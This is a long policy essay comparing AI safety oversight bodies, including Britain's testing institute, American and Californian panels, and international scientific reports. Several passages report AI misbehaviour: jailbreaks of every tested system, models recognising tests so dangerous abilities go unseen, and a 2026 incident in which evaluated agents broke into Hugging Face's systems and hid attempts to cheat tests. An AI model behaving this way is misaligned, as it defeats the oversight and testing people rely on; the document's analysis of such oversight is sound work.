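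The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on the accumulated tests. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. Testers could still bypass every system in some way, and the strength of protection varied between companies.

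That measurement is informative because the same organisation took it twice, but the hours depend on the testers' skill. If the testers improved between the two generations, the safeguards improved by more than the figures suggest. Several hours is also a small obstacle for a determined group, and one person who finds a universal jailbreak can publish it for everybody else.

Computer Weekly noted that the institute took care to present the *Trends Report* as data for decision-makers and not to recommend policy. Harris and his co-authors at Gladstone had far less evidence but proposed a new federal agency with criminal penalties. The institute held back mostly because its researchers work for ministers who would have to defend any proposal, and because they need the companies to keep sending models.

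Testing before release also gives a developer time to fix what the testers find. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the government's annual accounts, say the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. Some findings have become public despite being awkward for the developer. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister confirmed that the institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and a peer said it had found ways round Fable 5's safeguards. An author working from published sources could not have done this testing.

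Disagreement over how much the institute should publish goes back further. In 2024 the House of Commons science committee complained that the institute had said little about its results. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* reports that members wanted a list of the models the institute had tested before release, a summary of each result, and a note of whether it had asked the developer for changes. These requests are modest, and the third is especially important because without it outsiders can't tell whether the testing affects what companies release.

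An in-house team can also get an urgent warning to the top of government. In late November 2026, the institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who read passages of the letter to senior MPs on 30 November. The letter's main conclusion, as reported in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, was that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the institute remained "highly uncertain". By contrast, Gladstone had to spend months in 2021 finding a department that thought the subject was its job.

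The passages that Burnham read are a forecast, so they carry less weight than a test result. According to them, companies are using AI to build their next models and the evidence points to this accelerating, but how far it will go is a matter of judgement. The prime minister also asked the institute to publish the letter on the day after he had used it to support his own plans for an international agreement. Nothing suggests that he influenced the wording, but the public received the warning from a politician with a proposal to promote, which is a drawback of the institute's closeness to power.

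### Access that depends on consent

The institute has no legal right to see a model, so it can test only what companies agree to show it. It cannot stop them from releasing a model it thinks is dangerous. In May 2024, in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were concerned by suggestions that some developers had not given the institute access before release, despite the Bletchley agreement. They asked the next government to name any developers that had refused and publish their reasons.

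There were good reasons to rely on voluntary access in 2023. The companies made their promises within weeks, while a bill would have taken a year or more. Nobody knew which tests were worth requiring by law, and a team with one experienced researcher was in no position to draft them. Hogarth noted in his fourth report that ministers also feared early legislation would damage innovation. The companies also benefited, because skilled testers with knowledge of state secrets looked for faults in their products before customers did.

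By 2026 the system's weak points were easier to see. At a Commons hearing on 13 October, de Zoete said that the institute does not certify, approve or reject models. Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, agreed that the whole arrangement was voluntary for now. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that Anthropic's witness wanted mandatory rules and that OpenAI's wanted some, starting with incident reporting. Google DeepMind's representative, when asked directly about a legal framework, said that the company's priority was standards. Meta's was satisfied that Britain already had sector regulators.

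OpenAI and Anthropic also told the MPs how they would respond if the institute or an intelligence agency warned them about a model. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, OpenAI's witness said the company could pause training or deployment of a model it controlled, and Anthropic's said it would withdraw a model if the evidence of danger was convincing. Both added that developers can't always switch off a model that runs on someone else's computers. Hogarth's complaint about companies marking their own homework is still partly true, because although the institute now sets some of the tests, each company judges the evidence and decides what to do about it.

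The most detailed criticism is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, called the institute's work invaluable but listed ten gaps in British safeguards. These include no statutory powers to obtain models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. It said voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident, and leaves nobody able to act when public testers and the company disagree about whether a model is safe.

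The third of these problems is the most serious. A company can easily decide to fix a fault that takes an afternoon. The voluntary system is really tested when the company thinks a model is safe enough, the institute disagrees, and a competitor is about to release something similar. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports evidence that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, which makes such a dispute more likely.

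The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the institute. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent checks, pause dangerous training, and delay or ban a release. Keeping the two bodies separate makes sense because engineers at a company may talk less freely to a tester who can fine their employer, and researchers who joined to do science may not want to become inspectors. The drawback is that a second public body would also need people who understand frontier models. The institute finds them hard to hire, and a regulator without any would have to rely entirely on the institute's judgment.

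Even a strong British law would not solve the whole problem, because most of the leading developers are American. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. It is uncertain how much access the institute lost. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, though the institute had said in a letter that no organisation outside the United States could use Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also said that anyone who relies on another country's technology must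 be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is.

Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would give the institute leverage over models with British customers, but not over a model like Mythos 5.1 that nobody outside America could use. The institute therefore needs the consent of the company and, in practice, of the American government, and British law can replace only the company's consent. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* had warned in July that Britain might not be able to count on its allies for critical technology, and cited American restrictions on some AI models.

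Chinese developers increasingly publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the institute needs no permission to test them. But it usually gets them at the same time as everyone else, too late for a warning to stop the release.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should depend less on seeing models early. They want it to help British testing firms by maintaining Inspect and setting requirements for government purchases, and to do more research on subjects such as tracing what AI agents have done. Tools like Inspect would survive another quarrel with Washington. But they don't discuss a drawback of the proposal. A body that helps build a national testing industry acquires an interest in that industry's success, and may find it harder to say that the firms' tests are poor.

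### The government's answer so far

The British government normally has two months to reply to a select committee, so its formal answer to *Guardrails for growth* is due in January 2027. In April 2026, Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recorded Narayan's view that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, and that the institute's role was to build the evidence. In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026) told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", without committing to any of them. After the October hearing, Byrne complained in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that senior officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when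 it would act.

Burnham went further two weeks after the report. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles that he wants other countries to accept, including that independent experts can check how developers manage risk. He announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He asked companies for transparency and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. Companies can decline that offer, so this still falls well short of the statutory access the MPs had asked for.

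### The American teams

The United States built a similar body at nearly the same time, with a smaller budget but a stronger institutional position. The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes measurement standards and does not regulate. Christiano, from the British advisory board, became its head of AI safety in 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main point of contact for testing. Its tasks were to sign voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate national security dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assess foreign AI systems. This mandate is much like that of the British body after its own renaming four months earlier, but puts more emphasis on standards and on competing with other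 countries.

The American centre's name has since changed again. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that official American documents would call AI "super intelligence". By the end of November, the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) was calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It put the centre's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's. That implies a British budget of some $80 million a year, enough to pay for a Gladstone study every working day.

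Britain's funding gives it more testing capacity, but has not given it priority access to new models. When the White House wanted American agencies to see new models first, it reportedly only had to ask. The companies are under American jurisdiction and depend on the federal government for export licences, contracts and much else, so its requests are difficult to refuse. Voluntary access is therefore more secure in the United States than in Britain, even though neither country's team has a general legal right to demand a model.

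The American centre's weak point is its legal footing. Like the British institute, it exists because an administration decided to have it, and a new administration could reshape or close it. The House Science Committee's version of H.R. 9363 would address this by requiring the commerce secretary to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST within 60 days of the bill becoming law. The committee sent the bill to the full House by 29 votes to 0. It is still some way from becoming law, but the vote suggests that both parties on the committee see a use for government testers.

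The Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced in October 2026 is another body in the same field. It was only weeks old when the British MPs reported, so it had no record of assessments to compare with either testing team's. Its effect will depend on its mandate. A task force that coordinates agencies would do a different job from a laboratory that tests models. If it decides which foreign governments may see American models, it will affect the British institute's work more than any of the committee's ten gaps.

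## The case for a national panel of appointed experts: two American examples

Members of an advisory panel usually have careers elsewhere, so they can disagree with a government at less risk than most employees or suppliers. A researcher in a government testing team works for ministers, and a contractor may hope for another contract, but a university dean whose report annoys the governor keeps her job. She may not be invited again, which matters to some experts.

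Appointed experts also lend a study their reputations. A former supreme court judge doesn't have to persuade readers to take their work seriously, as a four-person company like Gladstone does. A panel can also get a lawyer, a computer scientist and a diplomat to agree on one text before any politician reads it.

The State Department put its question about AI to a board that already existed. California's governor instead chose three academics for the purpose.

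### The State Department's standing board

The International Security Advisory Board advises the State Department on arms control, disarmament, nonproliferation, cybersecurity, outer space and emerging technologies, including AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, the board meets at least quarterly and opens some of its meetings to the public. As a federal advisory committee, it must follow the charter and records rules of the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The secretary of state appoints the members, who mostly come from diplomacy, the armed forces, science and politics. They are security specialists, and probably only a few know much about training a language model.

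Bonnie Jenkins, then the under secretary for arms control and international security, asked the board to study AI and related technologies in arms control, nonproliferation and verification. Verification means checking that other countries are keeping an agreement. The board finished its report in October 2023, and the department released it on 16 November. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication on government business, the board divided its findings and recommendations among seven subject areas, which include:

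- nuclear arms and their spread
- dangers from chemical and biological agents
- weapons that operate autonomously
- trade, including exports and supply chains
- human rights and how states ought to behave
- ways to use AI in intelligence work

The State Department already negotiates or makes rules on most of these subjects, so the board was advising an office that could act on much of what it recommended.

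Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023) reports that the board thought AI tools could help the United States detect and deter hostile nuclear programmes earlier, but warned that AI "is likely to lower barriers" for biological and chemical weapons. This difference is plausible because a nuclear programme needs scarce material and large facilities, which leave traces in satellite images and trade records that software can search. Making a biological or chemical weapon takes less equipment, so lack of knowledge is more of an obstacle, and a language model may supply some of that knowledge.

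While the board was working, the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, a bureau under Jenkins, was paying for the Gladstone study. The department received Gladstone's plan four months after the board finished. The board's 68-page report is about a quarter the length of Gladstone's plan. The board considered how AI would change the department's existing work, including ways it might help, while Gladstone treated AI as a new danger comparable to weapons of mass destruction. The board's claim about lower barriers is narrower and easier to defend.

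Both groups worried about biological and chemical weapons, which mildly corroborates the concern, though they may have relied on the same published research and the same officials. Gladstone had talked to people inside the AI companies, so its study was the better guide to what might be coming. The board's study was more useful to officials deciding what to raise at the next round of arms control talks.

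A standing board was also convenient for Jenkins, who didn't have to write a tender or recruit anyone and could go back with other questions. The U.S. State Department's *Secretary's International Security Advisory Board Releases Three Reports* (2024) announced three more studies done at her request, on biotechnology in China's strategy for combining military and civilian research, the structure of multilateral disarmament bodies, and the limits of American security cooperation. A board that covers so many subjects can give an intelligent opinion on AI once, but it is poorly placed to revise that opinion every few months as new models appear.

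### California's working group

On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. He objected in his veto message that the bill ignored whether a system "is deployed in high-risk environments" (quoted in National Law Review, *Governor Newsom Vetoes California AI Safety Bill and Announces New AI Initiatives*, 2024). The same day, he named three people to help the state develop guardrails (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). The appointments let him reject the bill without seeming to reject regulation.

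The three co-led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Fei-Fei Li co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, is president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Jennifer Tour Chayes is the dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley.

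It is unclear whether the state paid them, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) mentions no fee in its account of how it began. The report describes itself as scholarly work by people acting in their own capacity. Most likely the three institutions bore much of the cost by letting their staff spend time on it. That would make the study cheap for California, but it would also limit participation to people whose employers allowed them the time.

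The co-leads recruited from their own institutions. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers. The final report has 23 authors, of whom fourteen were at Stanford, five at Berkeley and four at Carnegie. Several of them study the largest AI models, so California's panel had far more technical knowledge than a board of security generalists.

### How the group consulted

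The Federal Advisory Committee Act doesn't cover state panels, but the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models still consulted others. Its *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* restated the governor's request in December 2024. Twenty-four outside experts then reviewed a draft, including Yoshua Bengio, who had also advised the British taskforce, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who is much more sceptical about catastrophic AI risk.

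The group published the draft on 18 March 2025 and took comments until 8 April. Its online form had five questions, all optional, and required only an email address. More than sixty responses arrived, with academics, businesses and civil society groups each sending at least a quarter. The group promised not to publish individual responses or say who had made which point.

Some respondents published their feedback. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and universities that favours open development, released *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, cited an index that Bommasani had led, which measures how much AI developers disclose. The developers' average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. Because the field is small, a panel that recruits its best specialists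 will often receive comments that cite its members' own research.

Bommasani and colleagues list what they changed in the June version:

- They explained how state rules might fit with federal and foreign ones.
- They added that companies might challenge compulsory disclosure under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.
- They discussed protecting whistleblowers who are not employees.
- They put more weight on starting with a narrow definition of the incidents that developers must report, so that officials don't drown in reports.
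- They strengthened their criticism of rules based only on training compute.

The group also kept its own view on many points that commenters had attacked, and said so. But the summary names no commenters, so a reader can't tell whether, for example, the point about the First Amendment came from a law professor or a company that would rather not disclose. The promise of privacy probably brought in franker comments, as Gladstone's anonymous interviews did, but in both cases anonymity made the results harder to check.

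### The evidence behind the principles

The group argued that governments can act on AI before harm occurs, because theory, simulation and history also count as evidence. Nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode, for example, to know that it would do great damage. Bommasani and colleagues took their historical examples from the early internet, tobacco and energy. In 1988 a graduate student released a self-copying program that reached between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. Researchers had warned about such weaknesses for years, but by then the network's basic design was hard to change. Tobacco and oil companies understood the dangers of their products but publicly stressed the uncertainty.

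The group drew its motto, "trust but verify", from these cases, meaning that governments should use what companies know but have outsiders check it. Some commenters replied that AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outside testers, which tobacco companies never did. The group wrote that it did not mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies. The objection still has some force, because the three industries the group chose can show how secrecy does damage but not how often it does. Other commenters wanted examples of failed policies, which Gladstone's plan had also lacked.

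The group relied mainly on the first International AI Safety Report and on company disclosures for evidence of current AI risks. The June version could include events since the draft. In a test published that spring, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. In May, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The group's newest evidence on weapons therefore came largely from the companies whose claims it wanted outsiders to verify. Companies have some reason to play down such dangers, which makes their admissions more believable, but a frightening test result also helps them market a model as powerful. The British institute could have tested the models itself, but California had nobody to do so.

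The group's recommendations addressed this weakness. Several of its eight principles would produce better evidence through public disclosure, whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation, and a system for reporting harm after release. Reporting would be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. The group thought such a system would cost government less than other ways of measuring risk, but it also cited an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency's compulsory incident reports will cost billions of dollars over ten years, so the saving is not obvious.

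### Drawing the line between developers

The most useful part of the report is about thresholds, the rules that decide which developers a law covers. Gladstone's example thresholds were based on training compute. The California group compared four kinds of threshold, with examples from other areas of law.

| What the threshold measures | Example from another field | The group's view |
|---|---|---|
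| The developer, such as its number of employees | Workplace injury records: firms with ten or fewer staff are partly exempt | Generally undesirable, since small firms can build very influential models |
| The cost of development, such as training compute | Air pollution permits: 100 or 250 tons a year, depending on the source | Useful as a first filter, not alone |
| The model, such as its score on a hacking test | Children's products: at most 100 parts per million of lead | Promising, but few tests are trustworthy enough |
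| The effect, such as the number of users | EU rules for online platforms: at least 45 million monthly users | Promising, but developers may not know the number |

The group also asked when a regulator can measure each quantity, how easily, and whether an outsider can check it. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it can test a model only after building it and count users only after release. A rule about how developers must train a model therefore can't depend on the number of users. Lawmakers like compute because developers can estimate it early, but it is a poor guide to how people will use the model. Compute is also hard to count when developers use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.

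This is a better treatment of compute than Gladstone's because it uses compute only as a filter. A regulator could use compute to find the few dozen models worth examining, then decide from tests which ones need stricter rules. But the group recommended no number for the filter and no particular test for the next stage, and legislators would argue most about those choices.

### Why the group took no side on bills

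Bommasani and colleagues offer principles that officials "could consider" and state that they do not argue for or against any particular law. They left out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental impact of data centres because they understood the governor's request to be about frontier models. Several commenters found the remit unclear.

The group had good reasons not to take a position on specific bills. Newsom had just vetoed one, and legislators were likely to send him another. Endorsing a bill would have meant telling the governor what to sign, and opposing one would have looked like arguing on his behalf. Principles can also stay relevant when a bill's text changes every few weeks. The legislature later credited the group's principles in Senate Bill 53, which would have been hard to do if the group had condemned an earlier draft.

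The group took no position on bills but favored action. It wrote that evidence of danger had grown since the veto and that the opportunity to make good rules might not last. It also wrote that doing nothing would have extremely serious consequences if the people who feared the most extreme risks were right. Both sides of the debate over the vetoed bill could quote the group, because it also criticized thresholds based on training cost, which the bill had used to determine whom it covered.

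Some of the principles are too general to help either side. Probably no one would object to the idea that thresholds should match "sound governance goals". The detailed sections have more content, but readers who saw only the summary could use it to support quite different laws.

### Objections to panels

California's group published a draft in less than six months and a final report in less than nine, while Gladstone took thirteen months, so expert panels are not always as slow as critics often say. The group was quick partly because its writers already worked on the subject. A panel of busy people without such staff would probably take longer, and even California's took longer than the British taskforce needed to assemble a research team.

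A fairer complaint is that expert panels are too cautious. Neither American panel proposed anything as drastic as Gladstone's ban on the largest training runs, and both attached disclaimers to their reports. People who must agree on a text tend to drop whatever one of them can't accept. Whether that is a fault depends on the proposal. Dropping whistleblower protection would have made the California group's report worse, but a panel would probably have removed Gladstone's example threshold, which appeared to outlaw models as large as GPT-4, and that would have improved the plan.

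Generalists are a bigger problem for the State Department's board than for California's group. Experienced diplomats and officers know which proposals other countries will accept, but they may not notice that a claim about a model's abilities rests on a poor test. The members who do notice have to convince the rest.

The most serious objection is that whoever appoints a panel shapes its conclusions. Newsom picked the three co-leads himself, with no legal duty to balance their views, and they brought in colleagues. Ten of the 24 outside reviewers also worked at Berkeley. Some of the California report's authors had earlier helped the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a federal panel, to recommend a system for reporting AI harms, as they disclosed in a footnote. The California report recommends one too. The idea may well be right, but the two recommendations are not independent.

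An appointer can influence a panel without instructing it, by choosing people whose published views are acceptable. Newsom had a strong interest in the AI industry. When he signed Senate Bill 53, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) boasted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 top AI companies. Outside review and public comment reduce this problem because a panel has to answer objections from people the governor did not choose, but the panel still decides which objections to accept.

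The appointer also controls the announcement. In June 2025 the Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented the final report as a response to President Trump and accused his spending bill of gutting state laws against AI-generated child pornography and scams. The report had avoided taking sides on legislation, but most people who heard about it that day would have heard about it as part of a quarrel between the governor and the president.

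## The case for an international scientific panel

A national panel has little authority abroad. If an American committee concluded that Chinese models were unusually dangerous, Chinese officials would suspect it of helping American companies, and American officials would be just as wary of a Chinese committee's findings. Governments that distrust one another may still accept a summary of the evidence if each has nominated somebody to check it. They can then argue about how to respond to a risk without first arguing over whether it exists.

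Supporters usually point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Pouget and colleagues argue that international progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation requires shared scientific understanding, though such understanding doesn't guarantee progress. That claim can't be tested directly, but a treaty would be hard to negotiate if the parties disagreed about the danger. An international report also helps governments that could never staff a testing team like Britain's, because their officials can at least read the same summary as officials in richer countries.

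### How the International AI Safety Report works

The UK chose Yoshua Bengio, who already sat on Hogarth's advisory board, to chair the report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley Park. The report's secretariat is split between the British testing institute and Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. For the 2026 edition, it had nine named staff in Britain and five at Mila.

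Most of the more than 100 experts mentioned in official descriptions of the report did not write it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second full edition, put the writing team at over thirty and describe the review process. Outside specialists review early drafts on their own subjects. The writers then assemble a full draft and send it to a group of senior researchers, to companies and civil society groups, and to the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers adopt the comments they think appropriate.

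The rules for settling disagreements are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The chair has the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the content, down to the wording. Disputes go through four steps:

1. The advisory panel meets at least twice while the writers are working and comments on their drafts.
2. The chair and the secretariat look for a text that all the panel members can accept.
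3. If they can't find one, the chair decides.
4. The panel receives a near-final version, and members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

A government's nominee can therefore attach an objection to the report but can't remove a sentence from it. Ireland's nominee attached one to the 2024 interim report, recording a concern that its general tone was "excessively negative". At the IPCC, governments approve the summary line by line, so a country with the same complaint could have held out for milder wording without most readers learning of the objection.

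British officials have no more formal power over the text than Irish ones. But the secretariat advises the chair on whom to recruit, collates the panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits and advises on making the report suitable for policymakers, which gives it many small chances to affect the text. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) claims "no industry or government influence over the content". That is too strong, because companies and governments' nominees commented on the draft and the writers included feedback "where needed". It would be more accurate to say that nobody outside the writing team could force a change.

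The British government says that the chair and the advisory panel agreed these rules, but Pouget and colleagues describe them as Britain's own. Both may be right, because Britain published the rules on the day it announced the panel, so the nominees probably accepted a text that British officials had drafted. The rules formally covered only the interim report and the first full edition, but Britain was still describing the same arrangements in July 2025.

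The phrase "scientists whom all the governments nominated" is also a slightly generous description of the advisory panel. The July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice includes professors from Brazil, Chile, China and India, and Canada's chief science adviser. But it also includes France's national coordinator for AI, a Kenyan ministry official and Sony's chief technology officer, whom Japan nominated. The American nominee was a lawyer at the Commerce Department, and Australia and the Philippines had yet to name anyone. Officials are useful on such a panel, partly because Britain expects nominees to promote the findings at home and a ministry is more likely to listen to its own staff. But they are also more likely than professors to object to a finding because it is inconvenient for their government.

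### The editions, and the American withdrawal

Bengio's team presented the interim report at the Seoul summit in May 2024, six months after the Bletchley Park summit. The first full edition came out in January 2025, in time for the Paris summit that February. It covered what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can reduce them. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD had nominated people to the advisory panel.

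The field was changing too fast for an annual report, so the team issued two shorter updates in late 2025. The second full edition followed in February 2026, before a summit in Delhi. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could now reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. They also reported that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss dangerous abilities. This matters for everyone who relies on pre-release testing, including the British institute that houses the secretariat.

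Bengio's team narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, partly to avoid duplicating the new UN panel's work. This allowed more depth but left out topics that many governments care about more. Ashwini Vaishnaw, a minister in India, which hosted the Delhi summit, used his foreword to raise fair access to computing power and data, which poorer countries often lack.

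The United States did not back the 2026 edition. Its advisory panel has the same countries and organisations as the July 2025 list, minus the United States, leaving 29 countries. Bengio confirmed that the Americans had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. Nobody has established why. The Trump administration may have disliked the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international bodies and agreements more generally, as it did from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement that January. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment.

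The American withdrawal did little harm to the report's science. American academics still helped to write it, including Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, the lead writers of the California report, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers. The withdrawal did more harm to the argument for having an international report, because most of the leading developers are American and their own government had declined to endorse the evidence about them. China and Britain still kept their nominees on the panel, which is the kind of agreement across a political divide that supporters hoped for.

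### The UN's panel of forty

The UN's version took longer to set up. World leaders promised a scientific panel in September 2024 as part of the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared commitments on digital technology. Diplomats then spent eleven months on its terms, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025 (*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025).

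The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general, António Guterres, had to hold an open call and recommend a list of members for the General Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Guterres put the number of candidates at more than 2,600 in his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Three UN bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, reviewed them. The members come from 37 countries, according to Mila.

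The Assembly voted on the whole list on 12 February 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not take part in the vote. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", although her government had let the founding resolution pass without a vote six months earlier. The Inquirer reports that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

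Ukraine supported the panel but had serious reservations about the expert Russia nominated. Its delegate said the expert had close links to Russian state institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not oppose one member without opposing the other 39. The case for an international panel depends on governments trusting a review more when their rivals have also nominated reviewers, but Russia's nominee made Ukraine trust this panel less.

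The mandate calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus short thematic briefs whenever the panel considers them necessary. Like Bengio's team, the panel summarises existing research and does not test models. Its mandate excludes AI for military purposes, so it could consider whether a model might help a terrorist grow a pathogen, but probably not how an army might use the model.

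The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as its co-chairs. It published its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before governments gathered in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting that the same resolution created. The panel met its deadline, but most delegations had little time to study the report.

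The report covers seven areas, from the state of AI science to the economy, human rights and child safety. The panel's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also stresses that policymakers need evidence before they act, but that clear evidence may come too late. Bengio's other team described the same problem in February, calling it the "evidence dilemma". Because he helped lead both groups, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent groups would be. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio says that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable systems won't cause catastrophic harm.

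### What critics found in the preliminary report

Some of the first criticism came from people who wanted the panel to succeed. Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complained that the panel presented a consensus when its job included documenting disagreement. Forty experts from so many disciplines and countries must have disagreed about something. The panel stated that no member was expected to endorse every point, but readers could not tell which points were in dispute.

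This is partly because the founding resolution did not set out how the panel should decide on its own working methods. Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and so adopted a vague text. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states approves the rules. On the day of the vote, the British delegate urged the new members to settle how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the answers. Five months later, Tucker and colleagues were still asking for much the same. The older report is better on this point because its chair's powers are public, even if some readers dislike them.

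They also objected to the evidence. The panel rightly warned that AI developers carry out many of the safety assessments themselves, yet it relied heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or people close to them. A panel that only summarises published work cannot avoid this completely, but it could state which claims depend on a developer's own tests and how much less confident it is in them.

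Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticised the panel's definition of AI. The panel had adapted earlier wording from the OECD and the EU's AI Act, and he argued that its changes left out the people who design and train the systems. He noted that the panel attributes most harm to decisions about design and deployment. A definition doesn't have to settle who is responsible for harm, so the flaw is smaller than his title suggests. Still, lawmakers copy international definitions, and a court might have to interpret this one.

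### The first thematic brief and what followed

The panel next published a brief on a security incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some hid their attempts to cheat on the tests.

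The panel published the brief on 21 September, about two months after the incident. The accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), lists three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel found that all three had been present. It distinguished what had happened from what might happen with more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as a sign that these systems will remain controllable.

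The panel handled the evidence more carefully than Gladstone had. But according to the press release, "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a strong conclusion to draw from one company's test environment, even with the wider research that the panel cited. The panel issued the brief as an "advance unedited version" to have it ready for the world leaders arriving in New York, and Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Governments got an early account of an event they were already discussing, but with less of the checking that makes a scientific panel worth consulting.

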